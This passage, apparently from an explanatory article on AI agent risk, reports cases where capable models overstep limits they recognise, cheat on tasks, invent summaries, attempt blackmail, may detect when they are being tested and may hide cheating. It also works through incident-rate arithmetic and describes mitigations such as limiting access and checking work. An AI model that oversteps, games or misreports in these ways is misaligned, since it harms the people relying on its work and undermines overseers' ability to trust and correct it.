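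Anthropic was assessing its own product, though, and its verdict depends on tests that a model might recognise as tests. The day after the card's date, Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, began the series of actions that AISI later counted. The two findings are compatible because "very low risk" refers to the chance of serious harm from a model used with its normal safeguards, and AISI had removed some of them. But AISI tests these models professionally, and it had not expected the kind of behaviour it found to be so severe.

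### Rare failures in more capable systems

These cases show that some of today's most capable AI systems can recognise that an act is out of bounds and do it anyway, even though no one trained them to behave badly. The rates range from 0.7% of runs to every run, depending on the model and the task, but researchers chose or built many of the tasks because they expected trouble, so the rates do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. In nearly every case the model was trying too hard to finish something people had asked it to do, and none of the cases shows a system that wants power for its own sake.

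Whether more capable systems will do this less is an open question. Developers have good commercial reasons to stop it, since customers don't want to pay for invented summaries, and newer models' refusal to blackmail suggests that developers can fix at least the well-known problems. But the training that makes models better at reasoning has so far tended to increase cheating, and more capable models may be better at hiding it.

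Even a large improvement in conduct may not be enough. Suppose that an agent oversteps its limits in one run out of a thousand, and that the runs are independent. A company that carries out a thousand runs has a

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$$

chance of at least one incident. Now suppose that its next model oversteps a tenth as often, but is so much more useful that the company runs it twenty times as much. The expected number of incidents doubles. If the new model's greater skill also means that each incident does five times the damage, the expected damage is ten times what it was, from a model that behaves ten times better.

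Companies can reduce the damage by limiting what agents can reach and by checking their work. The person who rejected the Mythos 5 agent's work did not have to know whether the agent had bad aims, poor judgement or faulty instructions. But checking depends on people understanding the work. METR already found in 2025 that telling a cheat from a clever solution sometimes took careful reading by someone who knew the task well.
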